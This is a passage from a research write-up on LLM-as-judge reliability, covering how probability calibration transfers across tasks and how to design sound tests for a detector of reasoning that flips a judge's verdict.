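The same score can also mean different things on different tasks. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct. They corrected these probabilities using labelled items from one task, then checked whether the correction helped on another. Their main test covered eight small judges and eight tasks, which gives 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task.

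Platt scaling, a common correction, stretches or shrinks the probabilities and can also shift them all up or down. It made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of cases when fitted on the old task, and in 12% when fitted on just 16 labelled items from the new task. Temperature scaling, which only stretches or shrinks the probabilities, was safer to transfer. It made them less accurate in 13% of cases when fitted on the old task and in 9% when fitted on the new items. Each case had only 24 test items, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single result.

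Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab also tried a rule that accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5. When they adjusted the probabilities using Platt scaling fitted on other tasks, the rule accepted 37% of the answers instead of 74%, and the average penalty for errors and abstentions rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A user who corrects the probabilities therefore needs to choose the threshold again.

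A probability threshold that works on one task can fail on another even when both have the same share of correct answers, as Afrin and Shihab show with a constructed example. A judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. On the old task, these probabilities are accurate, so 25% of the lower-rated answers and 75% of the higher-rated ones are correct. On the new task, those percentages are reversed. Half the answers are correct on both tasks, but a threshold of 0.5 that works on the old task selects mostly wrong answers on the new one.

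Reversals can happen with real signals too. Bao and colleagues found that models were more uncertain about their next token on harder mathematics problems, but for some models this relationship reversed in reading comprehension and logical deduction. Adjusting the threshold can't correct a reversed signal. Bao and colleagues chose routing thresholds separately for each model and dataset, and warn that these may not transfer.

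### Testing a detector

A sound test starts with quick and reasoned verdicts from the same judge on the same labelled items. The detector should distinguish between verdicts that reasoning made wrong and verdicts that it corrected, rather than between wrong and right verdicts in general.

Such a test needs many items. On JudgeBench, the invented 60%-and-30% detector would flag about 130 disagreements, and the quick verdict would be right on 59% of them. The margin of error is about plus or minus 8.5 points, so even all 700 items would barely show that reverting beats keeping the reasoned verdict. If the verdicts disagreed as rarely as they do on RM-Bench, 700 items would yield only about 110 disagreements in total, and the detector would flag only some of those.

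Repeated runs are necessary because some verdicts would change between runs regardless of reasoning. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs per judge for leaderboards. Yagubyan found that the most variable questions needed 15 runs for a majority vote to be reliably stable. Researchers could use some runs to find items on which reasoning usually breaks the verdict and the remaining runs to test the detector. If they used the same runs for both, they would select items partly because reasoning happened to fail in those runs. With several traces per item, researchers can also compare a trace that broke the verdict with one that kept it.

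Repeated runs can't expose a judge's fixed preference for one answer position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Showing the judge each pair in both orders would reveal whether a detector has found bad reasoning or only a position preference.

The detector should also beat alternatives that need less compute, including the quick verdict's confidence alone. If a second model has to read every trace, a fair baseline would be a majority vote over extra runs of the judge that use the same number of tokens as the second model.

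Finally, the researchers need to fix the threshold and then test it on domains and judges that weren't used to choose it. Splitting items at random isn't enough. RM-Bench uses the same question in several pairs, so a random split could put one version in the training data and another in the test. Afrin and Shihab show that such leaks can inflate results. The gap in the share of correct answers between two tasks had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from transferring a correction, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. When they let the two measurements share labels, the correlation rose to 0.44.

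A detector that works on new domains but for only one judge could still be useful to people who run that judge. They would need to retest it whenever the provider updates the model, because an update can change both the judge's reasoning traces and the balance between verdicts that reasoning corrects and verdicts it makes wrong.
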